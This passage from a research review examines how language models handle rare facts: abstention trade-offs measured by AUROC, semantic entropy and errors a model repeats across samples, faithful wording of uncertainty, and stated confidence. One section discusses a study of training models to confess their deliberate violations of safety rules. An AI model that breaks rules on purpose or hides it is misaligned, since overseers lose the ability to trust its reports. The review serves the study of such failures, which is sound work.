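The next table shows how much the losses can differ for the same task of cutting errors from 25% to 5% of all questions. The third column assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width. The last two columns give the smallest and largest losses possible at a given AUROC, provided a higher score never means a lower chance of being right.

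| AUROC | Loss given by Yona and colleagues | Loss with two bell curves | Smallest possible loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 52% | 38% | 66% |
| 0.85 | about 28% | 27% | 10% | 38% |
| 0.95 | under 5% | 7% | 0% | 13% |

At an AUROC of 0.71, the loss of right answers is large whatever the shape of the ROC curve, so the main conclusion still holds. The claim that the loss becomes negligible only at 0.95 and above is not true in general. At 0.90, a model could meet the target without losing any right answers if it were as confident in a fifth of its wrong answers as in its right ones, and less confident in the rest than in any right answer.

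Yona and colleagues partly concede the point. They advise researchers to publish the full trade-off curve, because a summary figure such as the AUROC does not show how many correct answers a model must withhold to reach a particular error rate. Their argument would be stronger if it included curves from real models.

### The AUROC values behind the argument

The simulation matters only if real scores separate true answers from false ones about as poorly as the simulated score does. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results, naming three sources, and found that most AUROC values for realistic factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

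*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest study. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of task and model. Three rival methods averaged between 0.69 and 0.70. The models came from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, had at most 70 billion parameters, and are small and old by 2026 standards. One of the five question sets was mathematical word problems, and none consisted only of rare facts.

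In the second source, Savage and colleagues found that GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, according to Yona and colleagues. The third source, the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), compared many methods on the same questions. Yona and colleagues quote its values of 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini writing biographies, the task they consider closest to rare facts. Those values come from the better methods, and the full range for that model starts at 0.64.

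However, the comparison with rare facts is only approximate. A biography contains many claims, and the survey attributes the low values to the difficulty of scoring long answers. On TriviaQA, which has short answers, the survey's best methods reached 0.85 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Llama 3 8B, slightly above the range that Yona and colleagues describe. But many of the facts in TriviaQA are well known, which makes it a weak test for rare facts.

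Results from 2026 include higher values:

- *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports 0.88 for a confidence score that a small trained component reads from the model. Almost all the test answers came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set.
- *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested six models that assign a probability to each option. Their AUROCs ran from 0.78 to 0.90. GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave a probability of at least 90% to 77% of its answers, and only 2.7% of those were wrong.
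- *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports about 0.95 for a classifier trained on the internal states of Qwen2-7B, on both science questions (SciQ) and factual claims (FEVER). The classifier had trained on other items from the same set.

The third result contradicts the statement by Yona and colleagues that 0.95 is far above anything reported for knowledge-intensive tasks. But none of the three results establishes whether models can separate their true answers from their false ones on rare facts. Choosing among listed options is easier than producing a name or a date, and a classifier tested on the kind of question it was trained on may do much worse on other kinds.

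Even an accurate AUROC can overstate how well a score separates right from wrong answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine of the responses to the first question are right, and all ten get a score of 1. One of the responses to the second is right, and all ten get a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty responses but 0.5, no better than chance, within each question.

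Such a score is still useful for deciding when to abstain, because declining the second question removes nine of the ten wrong responses and only one of the ten right ones. Questions about rare facts vary less in difficulty, so the published values from mixed question sets probably overstate how well models can separate their true answers from their false ones on rare facts.

### Models that confess to misconduct but not to hallucinations

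Yona and colleagues also draw on an experiment by Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). Yona and colleagues report that training made models confess to deliberate violations of safety rules, but that the confessing did not carry over to hallucinations. They infer that hallucinations are more than bad behavior that better training could correct, because a model cannot report an error it does not represent internally.

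When a model breaks a rule, the evidence is usually in its instructions and the text it wrote. To report a hallucination, however, the model has to judge whether its answer is true, and nothing in the conversation would help it do that.

However, a model's failure to confess is weak evidence that it has no internal sign of its ignorance, because it can be uncertain without recognizing its answer as false. How one asks also matters, as Kim, Gal and colleagues found when they invited models to say "I don't know". The fault could therefore lie in that particular training method.

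Yona and colleagues also cite the finding that models which reason at length before answering often hallucinate more and abstain less. They attribute it to training that rewards a finished answer in models that cannot tell when they are wrong. This finding is ambiguous in the same way, because the reward accounts for most of the effect in their explanation and would have the same influence on a model that could tell when it was wrong.

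Their conjecture is thus better supported as a description of current systems than as a limit on what models can do. They present it as a conjecture and acknowledge the opposing position, that models do represent truth internally and researchers need better methods to read it. They reply that this would require one representation of truth that works for the whole range of rare facts, which they doubt exists. The mathematical results they cite, including the bound from facts seen only once, don't settle the question because they allow a model to abstain.

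### Faithful uncertainty

Yona and colleagues expect the gap to persist, so they propose a different goal. They define a hallucination as a confident error, meaning false information given without a suitable qualification. A model can then avoid hallucinating by expressing doubt instead of withholding the answer. If a calibrated model assigns 60% confidence to each of 100 answers, about 60 will be right. Abstaining on all 100 avoids about 40 errors but discards the right answers. If the model gives all 100 with a clear warning, the user gets the right answers and knows to check every answer.

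A warning attached to every answer would be useless, so the wording has to follow the model's internal uncertainty about each answer. Yona and colleagues call this faithful uncertainty and measure it in three steps. The first is to ask the same question k more times and count how many of the new answers contradict the original answer A:

conf(A) = 1 − (number of contradicting answers)/k.

The second is to estimate the answer's decisiveness, dec(A), the probability a reader would give to A from its wording alone. Another language model usually plays the reader. The third is to compare the two. For a response with a single claim,

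faithfulness = 1 − |dec(A) − conf(A)|,

and for a longer response the differences are averaged over its claims.

Suppose a model gives someone's birthday as 3 July, and eight of ten further samples give other dates. Its internal confidence is 0.2. If it states the date flatly and the reader's estimate is 0.9, faithfulness is 0.3. If it writes "possibly 3 July, but I'm really not sure" and the estimate drops to 0.3, faithfulness is 0.9. The calculation does not use the true birthday. Yona and colleagues therefore think the goal is achievable, because matching a model's wording to its internal confidence does not require more factual knowledge.

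Current models do this poorly. On a version of the score that gives equal weight to every level of confidence, a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence would score 0.5, and Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7. A follow-up study, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026), used a refined version of the score and found that GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to bring out their uncertainty.

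The team then trained two eight-billion-parameter models to attach a confidence figure to each sentence. The training rewarded figures that matched how much repeated samples agreed, and gave extra weight to responses where the model also correctly judged how close that match was. A separate model turned the figures into ordinary hedging phrases. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.60 to 0.82, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 0.54 to 0.83. The training questions all came from one dataset, PopQA, but the gains held on nine others. This is good evidence that much of the mismatch between words and internal confidence comes from training, as the incentive view predicts.

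When a model is trained on fixed examples to hedge, the examples go out of date as it learns, so a fact it has since stored may still be labeled "I don't know." Yona and colleagues warn that a model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. This would be especially damaging with rare facts, because the model would hedge every answer, including those it had learned well, and the hedges would carry no information.

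Faithful wording also leaves whoever uses the answers to separate the true ones from the false ones. A person who can check 100 hedged answers is better off than one who gets none. But a program that writes birthdays into a database must still accept or reject each one. If all 100 answers carry 60% confidence, it can either accept them all, including 40 errors, or reject them all and lose 60 right answers. The program can use the hedge to decide when to search or ask a person, which Yona and colleagues consider its main use in systems with tools. Where no such help is available, the utility tax is the same as before.

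### Errors made with full confidence

If all ten further samples also give 3 July, the model's internal confidence is 1, so stating the date without hedging is perfectly faithful, even though the date may be wrong. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that they are still hallucinations under their definition. The only remedy they offer is to add the missing knowledge to the model.

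Higher faithfulness does not necessarily bring confidence closer to the truth. Liu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning on both faithfulness and the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, so lower is better. For Llama, their method gave higher faithfulness (0.84 against 0.77) but a worse Brier score (0.26 against 0.20). For Qwen, it improved both measures.

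Benchmark scoring may also discourage the behavior that Yona and colleagues recommend. SimpleQA Verified, which Yona helped create, marks a hedged answer incorrect if the answer it gives is false. If 3 July is the wrong date, "possibly 3 July, but I'm really not sure" gets the same mark as "3 July". On this benchmark, a perfectly faithful model would score no higher than an overconfident one with the same knowledge.

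How much faithful uncertainty can help with rare facts depends on the share of errors that are honest mistakes. A model that words its answers faithfully would warn the user about a guess that changes from sample to sample, but it would present a learned falsehood or a plausible default as knowledge.

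## Whether false answers scatter when a model is sampled repeatedly

A language model normally picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, so the same question can produce different answers. Several methods for detecting hallucinations treat disagreement between these answers as a sign of ignorance. The more often a model repeats the same false answer about a rare fact, the less well these methods work.

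### How semantic entropy works

Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced one of the best-known early methods, SelfCheckGPT, in 2023. It samples several more responses to the same prompt and measures how consistent they are with the original. It needs no outside source of facts and no access to the model's internals, so it also works on commercial models that return only text.

Comparing the wording alone would exaggerate the disagreement, since "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" look different but mean the same. Semantic entropy compares meanings instead. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in their *Nature* paper of 2024. The calculation has four steps:

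1. Sample several answers to the same question, often ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second, smaller model judges whether one statement follows from another, and two answers belong to the same group if each follows from the other.
3. Give each group C a probability p(C). In the simpler version, this is the share of the samples that fall into the group. In the full version, each answer also counts in proportion to the probability the model gave to its words.
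4. Calculate the entropy of these probabilities, H = −Σ p(C) · ln p(C), where the sum runs over all groups.

Suppose a model answers a question about someone's birthday ten times. It gives 3 July four times, 15 June three times, 1 January twice and 9 March once. The group probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and

H = 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 1.28 nats.

(A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural.) The table compares this with other ways ten answers can group.

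| Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 |
| Ten different answers | 2.30 |

Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 whether the date is true or false. The maximum entropy depends on how many answers are possible. Random guesses on a yes-or-no question can't exceed 0.69, which would suggest fairly high confidence if the question were about a birthday, so a threshold that suits one kind of question may not suit another.

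Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, tested both versions of semantic entropy, the one that uses answer probabilities and the one that only counts answers, on three models from 2023 with four question sets. The AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.85, and for each model the averages of the two versions differed by about 0.002 or less. Semantic entropy therefore works almost as well for someone who can count answers but not see their probabilities.

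Farquhar and colleagues aimed to catch only hallucinations that are arbitrary, meaning that another sample would probably give a different answer. They call these confabulations, using the word more narrowly than Kim, Gal and colleagues do. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* goes further and recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate for medical use, on the grounds that an answer is more trustworthy when the samples agree. That is true on average, but such a gate lets through every false answer that the model repeats.

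### Errors that survive fifteen samples

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common repeated errors are. For each question, they recorded the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable next word, and then sampled 15 more. If the first answer was wrong and all 15 samples had the same meaning, they classed the error as self-consistent. They classed every other wrong answer as inconsistent.

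The experiment tested nine models from two families, Qwen2.5 (3 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), on trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. Inconsistent errors, where the wrong answer changes between samples, fell sharply as the models got larger. Self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about as common or rose slightly, so they make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

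Tan and colleagues suggest that the cause could be common misconceptions in the training data or biases acquired in later training, but they tested neither. Faulty answer keys are another possible cause. If the key is wrong, a model that knows the fact will give the same "wrong" answer every time, and a larger model will do so at least as reliably. Some of the errors that don't shrink with scale could therefore be mistakes in the answer keys.

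The count also depends on the sampling temperature. Tan and colleagues set it to 0.5, which makes probable words more probable. Suppose a model gives 80% to one single-word answer and 20% to another at a temperature of 1. Fifteen samples would all give the first answer about 4% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the first answer to 94%, and fifteen samples would then all give it about 40% of the time. So an error can count as self-consistent even though the model gave a fifth of its probability to another answer. Sampling at a higher temperature would expose some of these cases.

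The team then tested four kinds of detection method on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The methods included a probe, a small classifier that takes as input a model's hidden states (the numbers the network computes as it processes the text). For each model and question set, the team built two test sets with the same number of right answers and the same number of wrong ones. The wrong answers were all self-consistent errors in one test set and all inconsistent errors in the other. The table gives the range of AUROC values over the four models and two question sets.

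| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's words | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True), the model's judgment of its own answer | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition, because the researchers selected errors whose samples agree. If every such error has an entropy of 0, a right answer can tie with it but can't have a lower entropy. Ties count half, so the AUROC is half the share of right answers whose samples are unanimous. An AUROC of 0.45 then means the model was unanimous on 90% of the questions it got right. A few values are slightly above 0.5 because semantic entropy used ten fresh samples,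 which sometimes disagree even when the fifteen that defined the error did not.

The results for the other methods are more informative, since nothing in the definition required them to fail. P(True) got worse for every model on both question sets, so a model that repeats a false answer is also more likely to label it true when asked. But P(True) stayed above chance, and the probes stayed well above it. Self-consistent errors are therefore harder to detect than other errors, but on these question sets they were usually still detectable to some degree.

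### How much the share of repeated errors matters

Since semantic entropy can't detect repeated errors, its overall performance depends on how many of the errors are of this kind. The AUROC values for two groups of errors combine in proportion to the size of the groups. Let s be the share of errors that are self-consistent, and take AUROCs of 0.45 for these and 0.9 for the rest, which are typical of the results above. Then

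AUROC = 0.45 · s + 0.9 · (1 − s).

The overall AUROC is 0.81 if self-consistent errors are 20% of all errors, but 0.675 if they are half. A method with a published average of about 0.8 can therefore work very well on most errors and not at all on the others.

A system that answers only when all samples agree has another problem with rare facts, because the model gets more of them wrong. The next table assumes 1,000 questions and that all samples agree on 90% of those the model gets right.

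| Right answers | Share of errors that repeat | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Unanimous answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 20% | 720 | 40 | 5% |
| 300 | 20% | 270 | 140 | 34% |
| 300 | 50% | 270 | 350 | 56% |

The AUROC is the same in the first two rows, but unanimous answers are wrong 5% of the time in the first and 34% of the time in the second. A developer who tested unanimous answers only on common facts would badly overestimate how reliable they are on rare ones.

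In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) report real figures for the table's last column. They tested Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B on TriviaQA and on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. When all of Qwen's samples for a question had the same meaning, the answer was wrong 25% of the time on TriviaQA and 44% on Chinese SimpleQA. For ERNIE, the figures were 14% and 23%. The figures may be higher on Chinese SimpleQA only because the models know fewer of the answers, as in the table, and not because errors repeat more often there.

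### What to expect when the fact is rare

Predictions conflict about how often errors on rare facts repeat. One is that if a model has no trace of a fact, its guesses should scatter, as DeepSeek-V3's dates for Adam Kalai's birthday did. Ten dates picked at random from the whole year would nearly always include at least nine different ones, and their semantic entropy would be close to its maximum. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such incompatible answers as the typical sign that a model lacks the knowledge to answer.

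A model often knows something related to the question, and this can lead it to repeat the same false answer. It may have learned that a minor composer was Norwegian but not where she was born, and answer "Oslo" every time. If an obscure chemist shares his name with a famous painter, the model may give the painter's birthplace. A plausible default answer has the same effect. In each case the samples agree even though the model has not learned the fact.

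Partial knowledge of this kind seems to be common. In the LUMOS experiments, models scored well above chance on multiple-choice questions about entities that appear only once in their training data. This suggests that errors may repeat most often for moderately rare facts, where a model has learned enough to favor one answer but not enough to favor the right one. Guesses about the rarest facts might scatter more. No experiment described here tests this directly.

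Evidence that separates rare facts from common ones is scarce. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues split their results by how well known the people, places and things in the questions are. TriviaQA and SciQ contain many well-known facts, so the finding that self-consistent errors persist in larger models may not hold for facts that only a few documents state. An easy test would be to sort the questions by document count, as Kandpal and colleagues did, and calculate the share of repeated errors at each level.

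Whether false answers scatter depends on the type of question as well as the rarity of the fact. Dates, numbers and surnames have many plausible values, so guesses can scatter. A question about someone's nationality or profession has few plausible answers, and some are much more common than others. Two test sets with equally rare facts could therefore produce very different semantic entropy results.

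In long answers, a model can also repeat false claims across samples because each claim depends on the text before it. Short answers leave little room for this effect. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy on false claims in long responses by four Qwen3 models. Entropy was 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. For example, once a model has invented a person's birthplace, it may name the same school there fairly consistently.

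### Certain errors about facts the model knows

A model can also repeat a false answer when it knows the true one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. They kept only the questions a model answered correctly in all six attempts. They then asked the same questions in a different setting, such as after a message from a child who needs help with a school project, and collected the ones the model now got wrong.

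Researchers measured the model's certainty about each wrong answer in three ways: the probability of its first word, the gap between that probability and the next most likely word's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The model's certainty was above the threshold for between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers, so a system that abstained below that threshold would still have given them.

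Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make this worse. About 20% of the errors from the base version of Mistral 7B had a first-word probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the errors from the instruction-trained version had one of at least 0.9. Repeated samples from the instruction-trained version would therefore agree on those errors much more often. Most people use instruction-trained models, so tests on base models may make sampling checks look better than they are in practice.

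*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) also tested ordinary prompts, including some that asked for accuracy, because the unusual settings might explain these errors. One of those settings contained spelling mistakes and a character who only needed to pass a test. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but it named the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses.

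Among answers that had been right every time, 4–6% on TriviaQA and 7–14% on Natural Questions became wrong, depending on the model and the prompt. With the ordinary prompts, 9–43% of these errors were above the certainty threshold on average, depending on the model, the question set and the measure. The high-certainty errors also recurred across prompts more often than a random selection of the other errors.

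The study includes a good check that the models knew these facts. The researchers used steering, which shifts a model's hidden states in a direction typical of right answers and adds no outside information. Steering corrected 13–21% of errors on facts the models had answered correctly in all six attempts, but only 5–7% of errors on facts they had never answered correctly.

Before changing the prompts, the study's team asked each question six times with the same wording. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B was right all six times on 66% of the questions, never right on 31%, and sometimes right on 3%. On Natural Questions, it was always right on 31%, never right on 64%, and sometimes right on 5%. The two other models gave similar results. When these models fail to retrieve a fact, asking again in the same words rarely produces it. The team did not record whether the six wrong answers to a question agreed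 with each other, so the results don't show whether errors scatter.

Together these results suggest that sampling across different wordings of a question would expose some errors that repeating one prompt misses. The Greenland question shows that an answer can be stable under one wording and different under another. Varying the wording would probably help less with learned falsehoods and default answers, which can survive rewording. Both studies concentrate on facts the model knows, so they can't show how often a model is certain about a fact it has never learned.

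### Agreement on hard reasoning questions

More recent models show the same weakness, but the best evidence comes from a test of reasoning rather than rare facts. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The participants sampled each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

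Agreement among samples predicted correctness in every comparison, but only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. The largest model was the most consistent but not the most accurate. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini's samples agreed less often on the same questions, but its answers were slightly more accurate.

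Part of this agreement did not depend on the content of the answers. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions and found that GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer in only 35% of cases, and GPT-4.1 in 56%. The models also chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. A model that favors certain letters will look consistent on a multiple-choice test even when it is guessing. Short factual questions without options don't have this problem. On AIME, where a model has to produce a number, confident errors often differed from one participant's run to another's.

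Ding also ran a small exploratory check on three of Anthropic's Claude models, using 46 of the same GPQA questions. The table shows how often each Claude model chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on questions that both got wrong. The last column gives the rate expected by chance, given how often each model chose each wrong letter.

| Claude model | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Share | Expected by chance |
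|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The excess is statistically significant for the first two models but not for Opus, and the numbers are very small. Ding found that a minority of GPQA questions seem ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, which would also make good models agree on a "wrong" option. But both companies' models made most of these shared errors with high confidence, so neither agreement between two models nor agreement among one model's samples proves that an answer is right.

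### Looking for doubt behind a unanimous answer

If all samples agree, any sign of ignorance has to come from something other than variation in the answers. Ma and colleagues look for it in the logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words before converting them into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between the scores, so three words with logits of 22, 18 and 18 get the same probabilities as three with logits of 12, 8 and 8 (about 96% for the first word). Ma and colleagues argue that the level of the logits is also informative, because it tends to be higher on material that resembles the training data.

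Their measure, semantic energy, groups the sampled answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does. It then averages the logits of the words in each group's answers and reverses the sign, so a higher energy means more uncertainty. If a model gives ten identical answers to each of two questions, both questions have a semantic entropy of 0 but can have different energies.

On questions where all samples agreed, semantic energy had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.5 for semantic entropy. Over all questions, it raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06, such as from 0.72 to 0.76 for Qwen3-8B on Chinese SimpleQA. This is evidence that wrong answers can sometimes be detected when all samples agree, but the signal is weak. Even at an AUROC of 0.67, semantic energy rates a wrong answer at least as trustworthy as a right one in about a third of comparisons.

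The signal may also not hold for other models, since Ma and colleagues tested only two. Training does not directly teach a model to give familiar facts higher logits, because adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the score that training optimizes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this problem and attribute the pattern they found to side effects of how developers set up and constrain the network. Commercial services also usually don't give users the logits.

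Tan and colleagues look for the missing information in a second model. They give this verifier the question and the checked model's answer, and train a probe on the verifier's hidden states to predict whether the answer is wrong. They then combine its score with the score from a probe on the checked model:

score = (1 − λ) · (checked model's probe) + λ · (verifier's probe).

The team chose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, that worked best on a separate set of questions. On self-consistent errors, adding the verifier raised the AUROC for every model and question set. With probes trained on the other question set, the AUROC rose from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. The verifier processes the answer only once, so this takes much less compute than sampling ten or twenty more answers.

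The team compared four verifiers on the science answers of Qwen2.5-7B, whose own probe had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Combined | Best weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

The large verifiers helped most, and the best combinations with them gave no weight, or almost none, to the checked model's own states. One likely reason is that a model with 70 billion parameters has learned many science facts that a model with 7 billion hasn't. The two small verifiers, which have probably learned less than the model they were checking, added only 0.01 to 0.02. If the benefit comes mainly from the verifier's extra knowledge, it should shrink on rare facts that the verifier hasn't learned either.

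Tan and colleagues justify using a second model by observing that self-consistent errors rarely overlap between models. Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made such an error. This figure isn't comparable to Ding's finding that models from different companies shared half or more of their wrong answers. Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had just three wrong options. The 9.6% is a share of all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the much larger Llama model answered correctly. It also leaves out cases where Llama gave the same false answer in most samples but not all. A verifier that often lacks the same facts as the model it checks could therefore share far more than 9.6% of that model's errors.

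## Whether stated confidence and abstention track rarity

Researchers can test for ignorance by sampling a model's answers repeatedly and measuring how much they vary. Asking the model how sure it is, or letting it decline to answer, takes less compute. If models recognize their own ignorance, they should state lower confidence and decline more often as facts get rarer.

### Asking a model how sure it is

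Researchers can ask a model how confident it is in its answer, and they call the reply verbalized confidence. The reply can be a phrase such as "fairly sure", a percentage or a decimal between 0 and 1. This method needs only one answer and no access to the model's internals, so it works on any commercial model.

Verbalized confidence is different from token probability, the probability a model computes for the words (or word fragments, called tokens) of its answer. When a model writes "90%", it generates that figure as a likely continuation of the conversation, and the figure need not match the probability it gave to an answer such as "3 July" a moment earlier. Token probability is also an imperfect measure of confidence, because a model that strongly favors one answer may split its probability among several ways of wording it.

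*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) measured stated confidence and token probability on the same questions. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered only 16–29% of questions correctly. Their stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probability. For Llama 3.2 3B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 9 points for token probability and 63 for stated confidence.

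On four easier tests, neither kind of confidence was consistently better calibrated. The gap was largest where the models knew least, which is a bad sign for rare facts. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal did not remove the overconfidence. The wording of the prompt could also affect whether a model gave a readable number at all. With one wording, Mistral 7B did so less than 5% of the time on three of the five tests.

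A model's confidence scores can also contradict one another. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate their confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question separately. Only one option can be right, so the ratings should add up to 100%. Depending on how confidence was measured, the average total was 135–243% when the user proposed the answer and 198–315% when the model appeared to have proposed it. The models' confidence therefore depended partly on who seemed to have given the answer, which doesn't affect whether it is true.

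### Stated confidence on PopQA

PopQA is a set of questions about people, places and works that range from famous to obscure. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare ten confidence scores on 11 models, including GPT-4o and open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters. The table gives average AUROCs for five of the scores on PopQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions.

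| Confidence score | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| P(True), the model's judgment of its own answer | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| P(IK), a classifier that sees only the question | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| SAPLMA, a classifier that also sees the answer | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The two classifiers use the model's internal states and were trained on 2,000 questions from the same set, which gives them an advantage. But P(True) and the probability of the answer's words required no such training, and they still did much better than stated confidence on PopQA. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were right that was missing from their stated confidence, as expected under the incentive view.

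Much of that information may concern only how obscure the question is. Xia and colleagues show with a simulation how far this can carry a score. Each simulated question has a difficulty d, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the model answers it correctly with probability 1 − d. The confidence score is s = 1 − d, so it ignores the answer completely. Right answers then have scores with density 2s, and the share of wrong answers with a score below s is 2s − s². The chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one is

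AUROC = ∫ 2s · (2s − s²) ds = 4/3 − 1/2 ≈ 0.83,

with the integral running from 0 to 1.

P(IK) also does not depend on the answer, and its AUROC of 0.82 on PopQA is almost the same. The match may be partly luck, since the difficulty of PopQA questions may not be evenly spread. Stated confidence performed much worse than even P(IK). It apparently tracks obscurity only weakly, although recognizing an obscure question should be easier than judging an answer to it.

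Its calibration was also worse on PopQA, where the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 61 points, compared with 15 on SciQ. Stated confidence also varied little from one answer to another. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and compared the confidence scores of answers that differed in meaning with those of answers that agreed. On PopQA, a difference in meaning changed stated confidence by only about 0.07, compared with 0.25 for P(True). A model that answers 3 July in one sample and 15 June in another would typically give both answers similar confidence.

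Rarity is easy to detect in a model's probabilities. In *TailNLG*, Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026) measured the perplexity of names, which is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability. Little-known entities had names with higher perplexity than well-known ones. The little-known entities were those with few entries in the database Wikidata and a Wikipedia page in only one of three languages. But a model can assign a low probability to a cartoonist's name and still give his nationality correctly, so a model that lowered its confidence for every unusual name would be using the shortcut that Yona and colleagues warn about.

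### Confidence in popular wrong options

Familiarity could also make a model overconfident when a wrong answer is more famous than the right one. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*. In one example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the right answer, the less famous Marie de' Medici.

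The team had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers to each question and scored the popularity of every answer from 0 to 1, based on its Wikipedia page views. They built several versions of each question. One used randomly chosen wrong answers, and another, the "popular trap", used the three most popular wrong answers, each more popular than the right one. The team measured confidence as the probability a model gave to the option it picked, not as a figure the model stated.

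Averaged over 22 open models, confidence stayed between about 0.54 and 0.59 however popular the chosen option was, but accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular.

This collapse comes mostly from the design of the questions. In MuSiQue, the question set behind these figures, only 4.2% of right answers have a popularity above 0.7, and the popular trap puts each right answer among more famous wrong ones. A model that guessed at random would be right on about 1–4% of the famous options it picked, so 3% is no worse than guessing. The finding that 99.8% of errors in the trap went to a more popular option is no more informative, because every wrong option was more popular.

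A better test is whether famous wrong options fool models more often than random ones. They did not fool the open models more often, whose average accuracy over four question sets was 42.5% with random wrong options and 43.8% with famous ones. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous names are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. Stronger models, however, did worse with famous wrong options. On MuSiQue, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65% to 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 63% to 55%.

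The flat confidence scores still show ordinary overconfidence, since the open models answered about 37% of the MuSiQue trap questions correctly, well below their average confidence. But the results are sorted by the popularity of the chosen option, not the rarity of the fact, so they can't show whether confidence falls as facts get rarer.

### The hard–easy effect

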